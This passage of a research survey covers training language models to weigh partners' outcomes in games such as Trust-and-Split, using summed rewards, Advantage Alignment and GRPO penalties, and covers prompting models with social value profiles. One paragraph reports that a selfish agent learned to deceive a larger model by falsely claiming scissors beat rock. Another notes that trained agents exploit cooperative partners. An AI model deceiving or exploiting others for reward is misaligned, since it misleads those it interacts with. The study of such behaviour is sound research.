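The moral version's low prices are good for customers, but they don't follow from the utility function it was trained on. When two firms charge the same price, each earns the most at the monopoly price, so a *homo moralis* firm that considers only the two firms' profits should charge more than a selfish one. The fine-tuned model charged less, which suggests that it had learned a general idea of moral conduct, perhaps from the wording of the worked answers, and applied that instead of the utility function. Such transfer may be welcome, but a designer can't predict it from the utility function.

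### Training with weight on a partner's outcome

Few studies have trained language models with a weight on other agents' outcomes, and none appears to have varied that weight systematically. The most informative, *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025), gives agents an empathic weight of 1, like the utilitarian reward of Tennant and colleagues, and examines how they interact with selfish agents.

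Their training method is a form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The agents play the same game several times, and the method reinforces the answers that led to better results than the other attempts. When each agent received only its own reward, models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended up playing greedily in three games, even where they had begun more cooperatively.

One of these games, Trust-and-Split, requires conversation. In each round, two players privately receive rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. The players exchange one message each, then both state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they get coins in proportion to their requests. Giving all ten coins to the player who values them more is worth 100 points to the pair, an average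 of 50 each. If both always ask for all ten, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5.

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct in three ways: on its own reward, on the sum of both agents' rewards, and with Advantage Alignment, a reciprocal method. The table shows average rewards per round over eight training runs.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's reward | Partner's reward |
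|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of rewards | Sum of rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Sum of rewards | Selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Selfish | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Sum of rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on the sum did almost perfectly with each other. Chance decides each round who should get the coins, so they also shared the proceeds equally and couldn't divide into eaters and cleaners, as empathic agents did in Clean Up. With a selfish partner, though, they earned 10 points less than a selfish agent would have.

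A smaller fixed weight would not have solved this problem. Suppose an agent values each of ten coins at 1 point, and its partner values each at 10 and asks for all of them. If the agent also asked for all ten, it would gain 5 points and its partner would lose 50, so it lets the partner have them whenever its empathic weight is above 0.1. It makes the same calculation whether or not the partner would give up coins in return.

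Advantage Alignment lets the weight depend on how the game has gone. For each action, training uses an advantage, A, which measures how much better things turned out than expected. Agent i reinforces its actions according to

$$A_i + w_t\,A_j, \qquad w_t = \beta\gamma\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_{i,k}$$

where A_j is the partner's advantage, A_i,k is the agent's own advantage in the earlier round k, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the effect. If γ is 0.9, β is 1 and the agent's last two rounds each went 1 point better than expected, the weight on its partner is 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.81), or about 1.5. If both rounds went 1 point worse than expected, the weight is −1.5, and training reinforces actions that hurt the partner. Like the gifts in LASE, this weight reflects what the agent has gained and takes no account of the partner's needs.

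The resulting agents behaved much like Tit-for-Tat. They lost little to selfish partners, but they exploited unconditional cooperators and earned less when playing each other than agents trained on the sum. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play. The method needs the partner's advantages during training, but not afterwards. When Piche and colleagues tried it on another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down.

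They also trained new selfish agents against fixed opponents. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, the new agent learned to cheat. It claimed the coins by saying that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this. Against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate because it no longer benefited from exploitation.

*GTAlign* (2025) applies a similar idea to an assistant and its user. It compares training on the user's welfare, the model's welfare, a weighted sum of the two, and a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each to a power and multiplies the results. Like Nash welfare, this function favors balance as well as a high total. It gave the highest social welfare, with an average improvement of 7.2% across tasks.

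### A penalty that cancels out

In *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026) subtract three penalties from the model's payoff, for being exploitable, for colluding and for harming others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the penalty for harming others is 1.8 times the shortfall from the players' best possible combined payoff. If the shortfall is in payoff points, this penalty is equivalent to an empathic weight of about 0.64.

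The work of Arumugam and colleagues shows that a moral term added to GRPO can have no effect, because GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group average. Suppose two attempts at a game earn 3 and 1, and both receive a penalty of 2. Their rewards become 1 and −1, but each is still 1 point from the average, so the model learns exactly what it would have learned without the penalty. A moral term has an effect only if it differs between attempts, so Arumugam and colleagues calculate the exploitability penalty separately for each one. However, they describe the other two penalties as shared, which means these cancel out. The improvements they report, such as giving the opponents in their poker tests no advantage, are therefore poor evidence that penalising harm to others works.

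### Putting the weight in the prompt

A designer can also describe a social preference to a model without training it. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave eight models profiles based on the measured social value orientations of human players. The models then played the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns choosing either to end the game and keep 75% of a growing sum or to continue.

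Models given more prosocial profiles generally ended the game less readily, as prosocial people do. The profiles reduced the average error in predicting human choices by 25% in one version of the game and 36% in another. In the first version, however, a player that chose at random still matched people better than six of the eight models did. When Saponara and colleagues measured the models' orientations without a profile, the results depended on the type of prompt and showed signs of bias from the order of the options. This suggests that the models had no stable concern for others of their own.
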